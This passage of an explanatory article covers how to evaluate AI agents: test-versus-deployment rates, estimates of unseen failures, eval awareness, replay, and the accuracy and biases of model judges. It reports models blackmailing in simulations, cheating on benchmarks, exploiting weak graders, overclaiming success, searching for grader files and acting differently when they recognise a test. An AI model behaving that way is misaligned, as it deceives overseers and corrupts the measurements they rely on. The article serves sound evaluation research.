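Hand-picked tests can also exaggerate a risk. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues studied OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real user prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe responses to 16.9% of the prompts about violence. In ordinary ChatGPT use, the rate for violence was more than a thousand times lower, at 13.7 per 100,000 responses.

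Such a test could still be useful if its scores rose and fell with the real rate. Williams and colleagues looked at 13 cases in which the rate of a type of unsafe content in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one GPT-5 model to the next. Challenging Prompts predicted the direction correctly in seven. Three of the six misses involved extremist content, where the test found no failures in either model and so predicted no change. In other cases, the test rate and the real rate moved in opposite directions. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, for example, unsafe responses about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on the test but fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000 in real use.

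Anthropic gives a similar warning about Petri. A model's average score depends on how many seeds offer a chance to misbehave, and Anthropic calls that number "largely arbitrary". If a model deceived the user on 20 of 111 seeds, its deception rate would be 18%. Adding 70 seeds with no opportunity for deception would cut the rate to 11% without any change in the model. The scores are more useful for comparing models on the same seeds.

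### How many kinds of failure are still unseen?

Suppose the airline collects 200 failures from a random sample of runs and sorts them by type. Thirty of them are the only example of their type. The *Good–Turing estimate*, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next failure will be of a new type:

number of types seen exactly once / number of failures = 30 / 200 = 15%.

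The reason is that, for 30 of the 200 failures, none of the other 199 is of the same type. Each of those 30 would have looked new if it had come last.

If the 200 failures came from 10,000 runs, the chance that the next run will show a new type of failure is about 30 / 10,000, or 0.3%. If another 15 types appeared exactly twice, the usual approximation gives the 15% estimate a margin of about 7 points either way.

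The estimate is valid only if failures are independent and the next one comes from the same source as those already seen, so it no longer applies after an update to the agent or a change in what customers ask for. It also depends on how finely the airline divides failures into types. "Wrong charge" may be common, while the narrower type "right card, wrong currency" may have happened only once. El Filali and Bedar think the most important part of evaluation is having people read transcripts and build a list of failure types. The airline should settle the types before it counts, and it can't use failures from hand-written tests, because a suite built around known failures will mostly produce known types. The estimate also doesn't measure how serious the unseen failures are.

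Williams and colleagues calculated how common a new type of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 could be if their audit was likely to miss it. They had about 700,000 responses from real use and assumed that the audit would notice any new type that occurred at least ten times. A type that occurs once in 35,000 responses would appear about 20 times on average in that sample, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there were up to ten such types, the chance of missing at least one would be at most 5%. The audit found no new types, so any that existed were probably rarer than about one in 35,000 responses.

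The rule of three would have given a bound nearly seven times lower, but it assumes that the audit detects a failure the first time it occurs. Even the weaker assumption is hard to check. The evidence that the audit can find new types of failure comes from a single, fairly common behaviour.

### Can a small test predict a rare failure?

Good–Turing estimates how much is missing from a sample, but a developer may want to forecast one specific failure that hasn't happened yet. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this by estimating each query's probability of failure instead of recording only a pass or a fail. A query with a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous answer will almost certainly look safe in a test, as will one with a one-in-a-trillion chance, but the probabilities show that the first is riskier.

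They found that the highest failure probability in a sample of queries grows predictably with the number of queries. In the method's simplest form, each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the logarithm of that probability by a constant factor. Suppose the riskiest of 1,000 queries has a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest of 10,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴, so the exponent shrinks by a third. If the pattern continues, the probability is about 0.2% for the riskiest of 100,000 queries and 1.7% for the riskiest of a million.

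The forecasts worked for behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemistry, at up to about 1,000 times as many queries as in the test. The method works only if the test queries resemble real ones and the results follow a smooth pattern that continues beyond the sample. It is harder to apply to agents, because a developer can often calculate the probability of a particular short answer directly but may need many full runs to estimate the chance that a 200-step run goes wrong.

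Evaluators can also test risky situations more often than they occur and then correct for the difference. Williams and colleagues suggest this for future versions of their method, and cite *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell and colleagues, 2026) among the relevant work. Suppose 1% of the airline's requests involve a disputed charge. The evaluator tests 1,000 of those and 1,000 others, and sees 20 failures in the first group and none in the second. The estimated overall failure rate is 0.01 × 2% = 0.02%, or 200 per million. A random sample of 2,000 requests would probably have contained no failures. But by the rule of three, the failure rate among the other requests could still be as high as 0.3%, which would add almost 3,000 failures per million. The method works best when the evaluator already knows where most of the risk is.

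### Does fixing a known failure fix similar ones?

After the cancelled return flight, the airline might add "never cancel a return flight" to the agent's instructions. The agent would then pass the regression test but could still lose a customer's seat or special meal while changing a booking. The repair would be *overfitted* to the known failure, because it would fix the tested case but not the underlying weakness.

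Current models show some evidence of this. In earlier research, Anthropic found that models would resort to blackmail or corporate espionage in simulated companies. It has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, but still found concerning behaviour when researchers used Petri to explore new simulated workplaces. Narrow repairs would produce this pattern, but the new scenarios may also have exposed unrelated weaknesses.

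peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on LessWrong, describes a closer comparison. On a benchmark of tempting shortcuts, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next-best model. But Fable 5.2 also exploited a flawed task from Terminal-Bench 4.0 and misdescribed some of its solutions. The post concludes that it lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does. This was a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

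The best counter-evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which AI agents developed training methods to reduce ten failures, including deception and sycophancy. The strongest methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained against, in Petri's longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But each agent had to improve several benchmarks at once, so a narrow fix was less likely to succeed than it would be against a single regression test.

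Developers can check for overfitting by holding back whole families of scenarios. The airline might use scenarios about lost confirmations and disputed charges to improve the agent, and keep all its scenarios about group bookings for the final test. Splitting individual scenarios at random would be a weaker check, because near-copies of the same problem would end up in both groups. Once developers have read and fixed the failures in a held-back family, it becomes another set of known tests, and they can no longer use it to check for overfitting.

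Even new test scenarios can be run too late to catch a failure. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because it happened much earlier in the model's development.

### What if the agent recognises the test?

Tests can also mislead because models often recognise that they are being tested. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed signs of this in 1% to 2% of cases, compared with 20.6% for later experimental models. Some models searched for files with names like "grader.py". Suppressing this awareness increased covert harmful behaviour, so a model may pass partly because it recognises that it is being tested.

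The trend since then has not been steadily upward. Forkast, a news site, reports that Apollo Research found explicit mentions of being tested in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Williams and colleagues gave transcripts to GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test. It answered yes for at least 98.9% of transcripts in every group of conventional tests, but for only 5.4% of those from real use. This measures what the model can detect when asked, and it may notice less while working.

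Recognising a test matters if it changes what the agent does. In peralice's experiment, adding one line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate on one task from 34% to 7%. The older Fable 5.1's rate changed little, if at all, from 57% to 53%.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found the opposite effect in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, which compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in the safety tests than in comparable real situations, and the gap was widest for the models that most often misjudged what the test was about. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true purpose raised its score substantially, and telling it a false purpose lowered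 the score.

These results may be compatible, because peralice's line mentioned agent behaviour, which gave a clue to what the benchmark measured. If that explanation is right, researchers can learn more from what a model inferred about the test's purpose than from whether it detected the test.

### Can evaluators make tests more realistic?

For version 2.0 of Petri, Anthropic tried to remove avoidable clues that a scenario is a test, such as implausible users and inconsistent tool responses. Other clues are part of the scenario, since a test of how an agent handles confidential files has to include confidential files. Researchers rewrote the seeds and added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's messages and flags any that seem unrealistic for rewriting. Together, these changes cut explicit mentions of being tested by a median of 47.3% in Claude models.

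In more realistic scenarios, several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. Researchers read the transcripts and found that some models had missed the opportunity to act, because it now came later and among more routine material. The drop was therefore not clear evidence of better behavior. An evaluator should count only runs in which the agent reached the decision being tested.

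A more direct solution is to replay real conversations. Williams and colleagues took conversations with an older model, removed identifying information, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next response. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones. Replay was right on 12 of the 13 large changes, while Challenging Prompts was right on seven.

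Replay did less well at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, it was no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model, though it did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Its worst error involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay system and the real one, which engineers may be able to fix.

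Agents are harder to replay because their actions change the world. The airline can't try an untested agent on live bookings, and it can't rerun last month's requests on the real system because those flights have left. Williams and colleagues tried replay on about 120,000 transcripts of OpenAI employees using a coding agent, with another model simulating the tools. They gave the simulator the original transcript, a copy of the code, records of past tool responses and read-only access to online services. A judge then picked the simulated run as the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without those resources, the judge picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time.

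Outside researchers rarely have such records. Predictions made by replaying WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions made from OpenAI's recent data.

### What are ad-hoc tests good for?

Ad-hoc tests are very good at catching large regressions. If an update makes the agent cancel return flights in half of the relevant runs, five runs have a 97% chance of exposing the problem. If the update causes this failure in only 1% of runs, the chance of exposing it is about 5%.

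Tests for a single failure can also reach situations that random samples miss. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. Replaying a million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including it, but a written scenario can put the agent in the dangerous situation every time. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests for known risks alongside monitoring, replay and adversarial audits.

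If the airline knows how often a situation occurs, it can use a test of that situation to bound how often the agent will fail there in real use. Suppose its records show that one request in 100,000 comes from someone impersonating a passenger. It writes 300 scenarios that closely match those cases, and the agent handles them all correctly. The rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate in that situation, so impersonators should succeed in at most about one request in 10 million. Supporting the same bound by random sampling would take 30 million requests without a failure. The calculation is no longer valid if impersonators change their methods, or if the airline's records include only the impersonators it caught.

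## How accurately do language models grade agent transcripts?

Bloom, Petri and OpenAI's replay study all use a judge model to grade each transcript. Evaluators check a judge's accuracy by comparing its verdicts with labels from a source they trust more, usually experts who have read the same transcripts.

### One run, two runs or one bad step

In *pointwise* judging, the judge reads one run and scores it against a *rubric*, a written list of criteria. The criteria for Ana's run might be that she has a confirmed seat on a Friday morning flight, that the agent charged at most €80, that she agreed first, and that her return flight is intact. The evaluator can turn the results into a pass rate.

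In *pairwise* judging, the judge reads two runs of the same task and picks the better one. This suits qualities with no natural pass mark, such as how clearly each agent explained the fare. But the judge will pick a winner even if both runs failed, for example if both agents left Ana on her Thursday flight.

A judge can also search a failed run for the step that went wrong, which an engineer needs to know to fix the agent. Even people find it hard to agree on that step. If the agent misreads the date at step 3, searches for the wrong day at step 4 and books at step 9, one annotator may blame step 3 and another step 4. An accuracy figure should therefore state how far the judge's answer can be from the labelled step and still count as correct. In a 100-step run, a random guess has a 1% chance of naming the exact step but about an 11% chance of landing within five steps of it.

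Evaluators can check the judge's answer by correcting the suspected step and rerunning the task from there. This takes several reruns because the agent might have recovered without the correction. If the agent now succeeds much more often, the step probably mattered.

An easier task is to identify only which kinds of error a failed run contains, which tells an engineer what to look for but not where. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave judges a fixed list of seven or nine error types, such as a badly written database query or a misread result, and had them mark each as present or absent.

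### What does the judge read?

A long transcript can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so evaluators often shorten it. Tool results are the best evidence against an agent's false claims, but they are also the obvious thing to cut because they are long and repetitive. If a summary keeps the agent's message "your flight is confirmed" and drops the error from the booking call, the judge can't detect that the booking failed.

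*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of presenting web agents' runs to a model for grading. One existing judge, NNetNav, used a language model to summarise what changed on the page after each action. The paper's simpler judge was given the agent's actions and reasoning, plus only the final page, either as a screenshot or as an accessibility tree (a text description of the page's structure). When both judges used Llama 3.3, 52.5% of the runs that NNetNav passed were real successes, compared with 67.7% for the simpler judge. The two also used different prompts and scoring scales, so the summaries may not explain the whole gap.

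Giving the judge more information didn't always help. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, 60.7% of its passes were correct without the final page, 64.5% with a screenshot of it, 61.5% with its accessibility tree and 62.1% with both.

The transcripts show how judges made mistakes. One agent was asked to open the product in the second row and second column, but it opened the second product in the first row. It wrote that it had found the right one, and a judge without screenshots believed it. Another agent was asked to buy a box of cereal and stopped after putting it in the cart, yet the judge described a completed purchase. A third found the travel time the user wanted but reported the task as impossible instead of answering. The judge saw the time on the screen and passed the run.

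### How do judges compare with experts?

AgentRewardBench contains 1,302 runs by four agents on five web benchmarks. Six experts labelled the runs for success, side effects and pointless repetition. A second expert also labelled one agent's WebArena runs, and the two experts agreed on success 89.3% of the time. If both made mistakes independently and equally often, each was wrong in about 6% of runs, so even a perfect judge would disagree with some of the labels.

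Lù and colleagues report each grader's *precision*, the share of the transcripts it passed that the experts also passed, and *recall*, the share of the transcripts the experts passed that it also passed. None of the 12 graders reached 70% precision.

| Grader | Precision | Recall | Failures wrongly passed (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmarks' own programs | 83.8% | 55.9% | 4% |
| GPT-4o with accessibility tree | 69.8% | 83.1% | 13% |
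| Qwen2.5-VL with accessibility tree | 64.3% | 89.8% | 18% |
| NNetNav | 52.5% | 82.4% | 28% |

The last column is calculated by assuming that 27% of runs succeeded, roughly the experts' average on the three largest benchmarks. It shows that the programs and the judges made opposite errors. The programs rarely passed a failed run but rejected 44% of the successful ones. One program required the exact answer "Acadia National Park", so it failed an agent that gave that answer in a full sentence.

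These judges are now old. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests newer ones on 516 runs of 155 tasks in web research, file and database work, and office software. It reports the F1 score, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). Among 13 models that judged from the transcript alone, Gemini 3 Pro scored highest at 75%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 67%, GPT-5 61% and GPT-5.1 54%.

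The file and database runs are split roughly evenly between successes and failures, so a judge that passed every run would have about 50% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 of about 67%. On the database tasks, only four of the 13 judges scored above that. The other nine were not necessarily less useful than a judge that passes every run, because F1 alone doesn't show which kind of error a judge makes. A strict judge can reject failures well and still get a low F1 by missing successes.

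For most of the web research tasks in AJ-Bench, people wrote a rubric for each response and labelled the response themselves. Scripts graded the file, database and office tasks, and people checked the results. For 27 of the 516 runs, the label is a majority vote of six language models, two of which, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also among the judges tested. These runs are too few to change the overall results, but a judge's score on them measures agreement with other models rather than with people.

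### Why can a useless judge agree with people 90% of the time?

If 100 of 1,000 runs of a hard task succeed, a judge that fails every run agrees with the experts on 900 of them, or 90%. A second judge that recognises 90% of the successes and 80% of the failures agrees on 90 + 720 = 810 runs, or 81%. The second judge has a lower agreement rate, even though the first finds no successes at all.

*Cohen's kappa* adjusts for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

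kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two graders would agree if they kept their overall pass rates but assigned the passes at random. It is 90% for the first judge, which gives a kappa of 0. The second judge passes 270 runs, so its chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.27 + 0.9 × 0.73 = 68.4%, and its kappa is 0.40.

Of the 270 runs the second judge passed, 180 had failed, so its precision is only 33%. If 30% of runs had succeeded, the same error rates would have given a precision of 66%. Precision measured on easy tasks therefore shouldn't be quoted for hard ones.

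Model graders' flags are much less reliable when the event they are looking for is rare. Lù and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini the accessibility tree and asked it to flag harmful side effects. It caught 71% of the cases that experts had marked, but only 7% of its flags were correct, so a reviewer would have to read about 14 flagged runs to find one real side effect.

### How far off is the score?

Two numbers describe a pass-or-fail judge better than agreement does. The *false-fail rate*, *f*, is the share of successful runs that it fails, and the *false-pass rate*, *g*, is the share of failed runs that it passes. If the agent's true success rate is *p*, the judge will report

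observed = *p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*g*.

The judge in the last example has *f* = 0.1 and *g* = 0.2. For an agent that succeeds in 30% of runs, it reports

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.27 + 0.14 = 41%.

The score is 11 points too high because there are many more failures than successes, so the false passes outnumber the false fails. For an agent that succeeds in 90% of runs, the same judge would report 83%, which is 7 points too low.

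A second agent with a true rate of 40% would score 48%. The judge's errors shrink the real gap of 10 points to 7, because they multiply every difference between agents by 1 − *f* − *g*, which is 0.7 here. An evaluator would need about twice as many runs to detect the smaller gap equally reliably. The judge still ranks the agents correctly and, apart from chance, always will as long as both error rates are the same for every agent and add up to less than 100%.

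But error rates can differ between agents. One that ends its failed runs with a confident claim of success will probably fool the judge more often than one that admits the booking didn't go through. Say that the judge wrongly passes 10% of the first agent's failures and 30% of the second's:

| | Honest agent | Overclaiming agent |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 40% | 30% |
| Successes the judge passes | 36% of runs | 27% of runs |
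| Failures the judge passes | 6% of runs | 21% of runs |
| Observed score | 42% | 48% |

The worse agent now leads by 6 points, and running more tasks would only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong answer.

In AgentRewardBench, a GPT-4o judge similarly reversed the order of two agents. On WebArena, the experts found that the GPT-4o agent succeeded in 42.3% of runs and the Qwen2.5-VL agent in 33.3%, while the judge put them at 50.0% and 52.6%. These percentages fit 78 runs per agent, which would mean that the judge passed six more of the GPT-4o agent's runs than the experts did, and 15 more of Qwen's. Qwen's lead under the judge would then be only two runs, too few to show that the judge would always prefer Qwen, but the GPT-4o agent's seven-run lead in the experts' grades had disappeared. The judge also reversed the order on WorkArena++, a set of office tasks. The benchmarks' own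 grading programs reversed it on both, so using them instead of the judge would not have fixed the ranking.

### Correcting the score with human labels

If the evaluator knows the two error rates, the formula can be turned round:

*p* = (observed − *g*) / (1 − *f* − *g*)

An observed rate of 41% gives a corrected rate of (0.41 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 30%. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

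Estimating a judge's error rates requires runs that people have labelled. For example, a judge might grade 1,000 runs and pass 41% of them. Experts have separately labelled 100 similar runs, 30 successes and 70 failures, and the judge was wrong on three of the successes and 14 of the failures. It therefore passed 90% of the successes and 20% of the failures. Correcting for these rates gives a success rate of 30%, with a standard error of about 5.8 points. The error is this large because the rates are estimated from small samples and the correction divides by the difference between them, 0.7, which magnifies any error. If the experts' 100 runs had been a random sample of the 1,000, their labels alone would have given a standard error of 4.6 points, so using the judge would have made the estimate less precise.

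With a random sample there is a better method. The evaluator splits the 100 labelled runs by the judge's verdict and checks how many in each group really succeeded. If the judge passed 41 of them, and 27 of those were real successes, while three of the 59 it failed were also successes, the estimate is

0.41 × (27/41) + 0.59 × (3/59) = 0.27 + 0.03 = 30%.

The standard error is now about 3.6 points. Without a judge, the experts would have had to label about 162 runs instead of 100 to get the same precision. That reduction in labeling is useful but modest for 1,000 judged runs. Even with unlimited judged runs, the 100 expert labels would only give the precision of about 174 labels without a judge.

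*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) cites earlier work showing that when a judge is only as accurate as the model it evaluates, correction methods can at best halve the number of human labels needed. This limit matters most for the newest models, because nobody has a stronger model to judge them.

### When does the correction stop working?

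The correction assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new runs as on the labelled ones, which may not hold for a new agent. Suppose the evaluator measured a false-pass rate of 20%, but the judge passes 30% of the new agent's failures. If the agent's true pass rate is 30%, it will score 48%. The formula will reduce that to 40%, which is still 10 points too high, and the error can't be detected from the calculation alone.

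The correction sometimes gives an impossible pass rate. For example, an observed score of 15% with a false-pass rate of 20% gives a corrected rate of −7%. This can happen by chance when the true rate is near zero, but it can also mean that the judge has become stricter or that the new failures are easier to spot.

A judge's precision can also change with the tasks. In AgentRewardBench, the GPT-4o judge's precision was 95% on WorkArena, which has basic tasks in workplace software, and 63% on WorkArena++, which combines such tasks into longer ones. Precision would fall somewhat on harder tasks even if the judge's error rates stayed constant, but an evaluator who had checked the judge only on the basic tasks would have trusted it far too much on the longer ones.

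A new version of the judge is the easiest change to handle because the experts' labels on old transcripts are still valid. The evaluator can run the new judge on those transcripts and recalculate both error rates without paying for more labels. A new agent or a new kind of task requires new labels. Evaluators who update their agent every week may find it more practical to have someone label a small random sample of each week's runs than to rely on one large, older study.

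### Do rubrics, panels and human review help?

Anthropic recommends a clear, structured rubric and a separate judge for each dimension, so that one judge checks whether Ana consented and another checks whether the agent was polite. It also recommends letting a judge answer "unknown" when it lacks evidence. These recommendations seem sensible, but Anthropic gives no figures for how much they improve accuracy. The 15-point difference in precision between NNetNav's summaries and the simpler design suggests that what the judge reads deserves at least as much attention as how its rubric is worded.

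A person should read the runs that a model grader marks "unknown". Leaving them out of the score assumes that they succeeded as often as the rest, just as it does for runs that used a shortcut. They may well have succeeded less often, since missing evidence of a booking is often a sign that there isn't one.

Combining judges helps if they make different mistakes. The table below uses the earlier judge, with a 10% false-fail rate and a 20% false-pass rate, and assumes that the judges' errors are independent and that people are always right.

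| Method | False-fail rate | False-pass rate | Score when the true rate is 30% | Runs a person reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 10% | 20% | 41% | None |
| Majority of three judges | 2.8% | 10.4% | 36% | None |
| Two judges, with a person deciding disagreements | 1% | 4% | 32.5% | 28% |

Having a person review the transcripts on which two judges disagree works better than adding a third judge, but the reviewer has to read more than a quarter of all transcripts. For runs of several hundred steps, this review may cost more than the judges.

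It is also generous to assume that the judges err independently, because judges that read the same transcript can all believe the same false claim. If 10% of failures fool every judge, and the rest of each judge's false passes are independent, the false-pass rate with human review rises from 4% to about 11%. Human review would miss the failures that fool every judge, because the reviewer sees only the runs on which the judges disagree. Reviewers should therefore also read a random sample of the runs on which the judges agree, particularly those they pass.

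### Judging research is harder than checking completion

In the examples so far, the judge checked a fact, such as whether Ana has her seat. Some agents write research proposals, and the judge has to assess whether an idea is worth pursuing, which experts often disagree about.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5. To get usable labels, the team had the researchers discuss their disagreements in pairs and then revise their scores. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others came from misreading the proposal. Keeping only preferences that researchers still held strongly after discussion raised estimated human agreement from 53% to 68%. The team then kept only proposal pairs whose scores differed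 by at least two points, which left 92 pairs and raised estimated agreement to 77%.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels on 60% of pairs. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to 50%, the rate expected from guessing, although both were among the leaders on general agent benchmarks. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so the ranking of the models is unreliable, and even Fable 5's lead over guessing could be due to chance. The team thinks future models could match human researchers.

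A judge at this level is of little use for comparing agents. Suppose agent X really writes the better proposal in 70% of pairs. A judge that picks the better one 60% of the time, whichever agent wrote it, will prefer X in

0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54%

of pairs. X's lead over an even split has shrunk from 20 points to 4, so detecting it takes about 25 times as many pairs. At 50% accuracy the lead vanishes, and no correction can bring it back.

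Fable 5 did better on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, getting 69% right. If those 74 were among the 92 pairs, it got only about four of the other 18 right, which is worse than guessing. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how directly each one answers it. The researchers may have cared more about whether the work would succeed. A better prompt might reduce this weakness.

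One commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor Fable 5 had a fair chance to judge the proposals. By the commenter's estimate, people spent only about 10 minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and Fable 5 used few tokens and had no web search. More effort could improve the models' judgments, but it could also change the researchers' labels.

Evaluators can collect more labels if they accept weaker ones. SoundnessBench (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,099 real research proposals, with labels derived from reviewers' comments. Experts judged only 327 of them from the proposal alone, which is all a model is given.

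A low score on TASTE shows that a model disagrees with experienced researchers. Finding out which of them was right would require running the proposed experiments, and the results could serve as a different kind of label.

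## Which biases do model graders show?

A judge that overlooks the wrong date in Ana's booking makes an error. It has a *bias* if something irrelevant to quality changes its verdict, for example if it passes the same booking only when the agent's message has headings and bold type. A more capable judge should make fewer errors, but it won't necessarily be less biased. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested two judges that each judged about 83% of ordinary pairs of answers correctly. Irrelevant changes turned 11% of one judge's correct verdicts into wrong ones, and 23% of the other's.

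### Changing one thing at a time

To isolate a bias, an evaluator gets a judge's verdict on two answers, changes one feature that shouldn't matter, and gets a second verdict. Counting the changed verdicts isn't enough, because verdicts also change when the answers stay the same. When Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro showed Claude Haiku 4.5 the same 438 pairs of answers twice, its verdict changed on 116 of them (*Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, 2026).

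Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, subtract this noise. Their measure, the *excess*, is the share of verdicts that change after the alteration minus the share that change on a plain repeat. Suppose a judge changes 10% of its verdicts by chance, and bold type alone would change 20%. If the two causes are independent, the share that changes is

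0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26%,

because chance turns some of the affected verdicts back. The excess is 26 − 10 = 16 points, a little below the true 20. So the measure can understate a bias, but apart from sampling error it doesn't overstate one.

The test covered two old judges and five from 2026: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. The table shows how many verdicts per 100 each change altered, beyond what would be expected by chance.

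| Change | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five judges from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the order of the answers | 37 | 21 | 1 to 6 |
| Pad the worse answer | 16 | 2 | 0 to 3 |
| Pad the better answer | 7 | 4 | 10 to 19 |
| Add a made-up citation to the worse answer | 13 | 12 | 9 to 32 |
| Add a made-up citation to the better answer | 7 | 14 | 26 to 35 |
| Rewrite either answer in an emotional tone | 17 | 30 | 29 to 38 |

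In 2023, Zheng and colleagues reported that model judges favoured answers based on their position, length and authorship. Position now has little effect on strong judges, and padding counts against an answer.

### Order

Smaller and older judges can still be very sensitive to the order of the answers. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested judges from four families of open models released in 2024. When the researchers swapped the two answers, the judges picked a different winner in 55.4% of cases.

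A figure that high means that the order of the answers is affecting the judge's choices. If order had no effect, and the judge picked a given answer with probability *q* each time, independently, it would contradict itself with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), which is at most 50%.

The usual remedy is to ask the judge in both orders and average the verdicts. This cancels any general advantage of coming first but takes twice as many judge calls. A pair with opposite verdicts also becomes a tie, so the evaluator loses whatever real preference the judge had. For the judges Awuni and colleagues tested, more than half the comparisons would become ties.

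A small average effect can also hide a lot of inconsistency. In *BabelJudge*, a toolkit for testing judges, KC (2026) examined a small Qwen 2.5 model on pairs of English answers. The better answer won only 7 percentage points more often when it came first, but the judge changed its verdict on 37% of pairs when the order was swapped.

### Length and formatting

For the padding tests, a model added redundant sentences to answers. GPT-6.1 Sol chose the better answer in 94% of the original pairs, but in only 75% when that answer was padded. Padding the worse answer made little difference, because the judge was already rejecting it. The benchmark that Lukassen and colleagues adapted padded only the worse answer, so it would have shown almost no length bias in the 2026 judges.

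Some of this reaction may be justified, since padding makes an answer harder to read, but the judges were prompted to ignore length. Other evidence suggests that judges rely on raw length more than people do. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), judges' ratings of a model's wordiness correlated at 0.87 with the length of its responses, compared with 0.44 for human ratings.

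Some chat leaderboards, such as AlpacaEval 2.0, use a statistical model to adjust win rates for answer length. The adjustment can also remove credit for useful material that made an answer longer. Newer judges penalize padding that older ones rewarded, so evaluators have to re-estimate the adjustment when they change judges.

The best figures on formatting bias come from 2025 models. Zhou and colleagues had a model add attractive formatting to the worse answer and remove it from the better one. This changed 22% of correct verdicts to wrong ones for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 18% for DeepSeek-R1 and 14% for o4-mini.

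Chance reversals inflate those rates. But the team also discarded any pair for which Gemini 2.5 Pro no longer agreed with the original human preference after the rewrite, which may have lowered them. The filter was meant to remove rewrites that had changed the answers' quality, but it would also remove pairs whose formatting had led Gemini to the wrong answer, and those pairs may well do the same to other judges.

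An evaluator can convert both answers to plain text before judging them. This is an easy fix, but it also removes tables and lists that would have helped a reader.

### Confidence, emotion and citations

Newer model graders are less swayed by how certain a wrong answer sounds. Zhou and colleagues made the worse answer more assertive and the better one less assertive. This change made 35% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's correct verdicts wrong, compared with 6% to 12% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1.

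Emotional tone has a much larger effect. Lukassen and colleagues tested judges on cheerful, sad, angry and fearful versions of the same answers. The median accuracy of the 2026 judges fell from 97% to 30% when the better answer had the emotional tone, but hardly changed when the worse answer had it.

It is hard to say how much of that drop is bias. One angry rewrite of a maths answer includes the line "Do I have to spell it out for you?" A person might also prefer the calmer answer, especially since both answers in these pairs are correct and differ mainly in clarity. Lukassen and colleagues accept that the rewrites may have changed more than tone, and that only human judgments of the same answers could settle the question.

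The citation results have a similar problem. Adding a made-up citation to the better answer cut the 2026 judges' median accuracy from 67% to 31%. Adding one to the worse answer raised accuracy to 89%, so a test that put citations only there would make a biased judge look unusually good. But some of the citations were absurd, such as one that had Nelson Mandela commenting in 1994 on a bird leaving its nest. Distrusting such a citation is reasonable, and the test doesn't show how judges treat real sources.

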